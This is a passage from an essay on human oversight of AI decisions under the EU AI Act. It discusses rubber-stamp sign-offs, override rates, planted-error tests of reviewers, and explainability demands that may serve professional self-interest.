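According to epocrates, a medical reference service, for each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with it adequately. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. The study was small, and physicians might be more careful with real patients. But they might be less careful if errors were rarer than four in 18, because they would get used to finding nothing wrong.

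These physicians were well qualified to judge the replies, so lack of medical knowledge probably wasn't the main problem. Health professionals also don't accept everything AI writes. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed the computer logs of 75 health professionals at a New York health system and found that they used AI drafts only 19.4% of the time. But they may have rejected drafts because of their style, and the figure doesn't show how many errors they noticed in the drafts they used.

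Reviewers may also have good reason to check less as AI gets better. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives the example of a short financial report that takes 27 minutes to check line by line, where a missed error wastes 10 hours (600 minutes). Checking every line therefore saves time only if the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. At 4%, a reviewer who wanted to save time would sign without checking everything, and one report in 25 would still be wrong.

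If an escaped error caused a loss of 100 hours instead, full checking would be worthwhile above 0.45%. That loss often falls on a patient or an applicant rather than the overseer. Overseers have even less reason to check if their employer measures only how many cases they finish. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overseers face no career penalty for overriding a system, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, and be able to see its confidence and limits when they decide.

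### Signatures without understanding

One form of pretext is a sign-off that implies an understanding nobody has. The bank's employee approves every score, and the bank tells its regulator that a person reviewed each decision. The employee may sincerely believe that glancing at a score counts as a review. Green warns that such arrangements make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and let the agency and the vendor shift the blame to the employee.

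Explanations can be just as empty. BEUC fears that without clear guidelines, Article 86 could become "a purely formal obligation". For example, a bank might truthfully write that a credit score was one of several factors in its decision without helping the applicant find a mistake. BEUC wants explanations to include the data the bank used and how it led to the outcome. BEUC campaigns for consumers, so it favors a broad reading, but the Court's ruling on the GDPR gives that reading some support.

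Override rates provide some evidence. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases and its overseer overrides only 0.1%, the overseer catches at most 2% of the mistakes. A high rate is harder to interpret, as the American judges show. Regulators would need to know how often the overrides were right, which is hard to establish if, for example, a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

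Time per case can expose the worst oversight. An employee who approves a 20-page file in 40 seconds has not read it. But spending ten minutes on a file doesn't prove that anyone understood it, and employees who know they are being timed can leave the file open without reading it.

The best test is to plant errors among the ordinary cases without telling the overseers where they are, and to remove any missed errors before someone acts on them. The test should include enough errors to estimate the detection rate precisely. If an overseer caught 15 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The test should also count false alarms, because an overseer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

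Researchers already test AI reviewers this way. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms and does not know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as other errors. The tasks differed too much for a firm comparison, but people may be able to catch omissions that AI reviewers all miss.

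Testing whether overseers catch errors doesn't directly measure the understanding that Article 14 describes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats proper understanding as one part of effective oversight, so regulators must still decide how to measure it. Before overseers see any output, regulators could ask them to predict which kinds of cases the system will handle badly, and then compare the predictions with its actual errors. Overseers who did no better than chance would not understand the system's limitations, whatever training they had completed.

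### Demands for understanding that serve another purpose

People can also demand understanding to protect a profession or delay a rival. An association of radiologists might insist that a new program explain every reading of a scan, mainly to protect its members' jobs. A company with a simple, older product might ask regulators to require a type of explanation that only simple products can provide. Either demand could keep out a better system while sounding like concern for safety.

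Evidence that radiologists demand explanations to protect their jobs would come mostly from comparing the standards they apply to people and to programs. Radiologists can't always explain their own readings, so an association that accepts a colleague's unexplained judgment but rejects a program that makes fewer errors should have to say why. It should also say in advance what explanation would satisfy it. If a developer provides that explanation and the association immediately asks for something else, the demand begins to look like an excuse. Regulators could also compare error rates at hospitals with and without the rule. If the rule reduced mistakes, it would be worth having even if it also protected radiologists' jobs.

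Override rates and planted errors are also useful for judging a law that requires a professional to review every case for a fee. If the reviewers almost never change anything and miss most planted errors, the requirement protects only their income, and their signatures imply an understanding they don't have.

The AI Act itself may favor established companies. Under the Omnibus, the rules for high-risk systems generally don't apply to a system put on the market before the new deadlines, unless its design changes significantly. A provider that lawfully sells one unit in time can go on selling identical ones. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but a private company could use an old, opaque system indefinitely while a new competitor had to meet Articles 13 and 14. The exemption would also discourage providers from improving an old system, because a significant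 redesign would bring it under the rules. The stated aims are to give providers enough time and to make the rules clear, and there is no need to suspect another motive.

People who demand that an AI's work be understandable may be right even if they stand to gain from the demand. Some mathematicians who object to AI proofs may be protecting their careers, but their objections may still be sound. Radiologists who would gain from a ban on a program could likewise be right that it is unsafe. Such motives are a reason to test these claims, ideally with reviewers who have nothing to gain from either answer.
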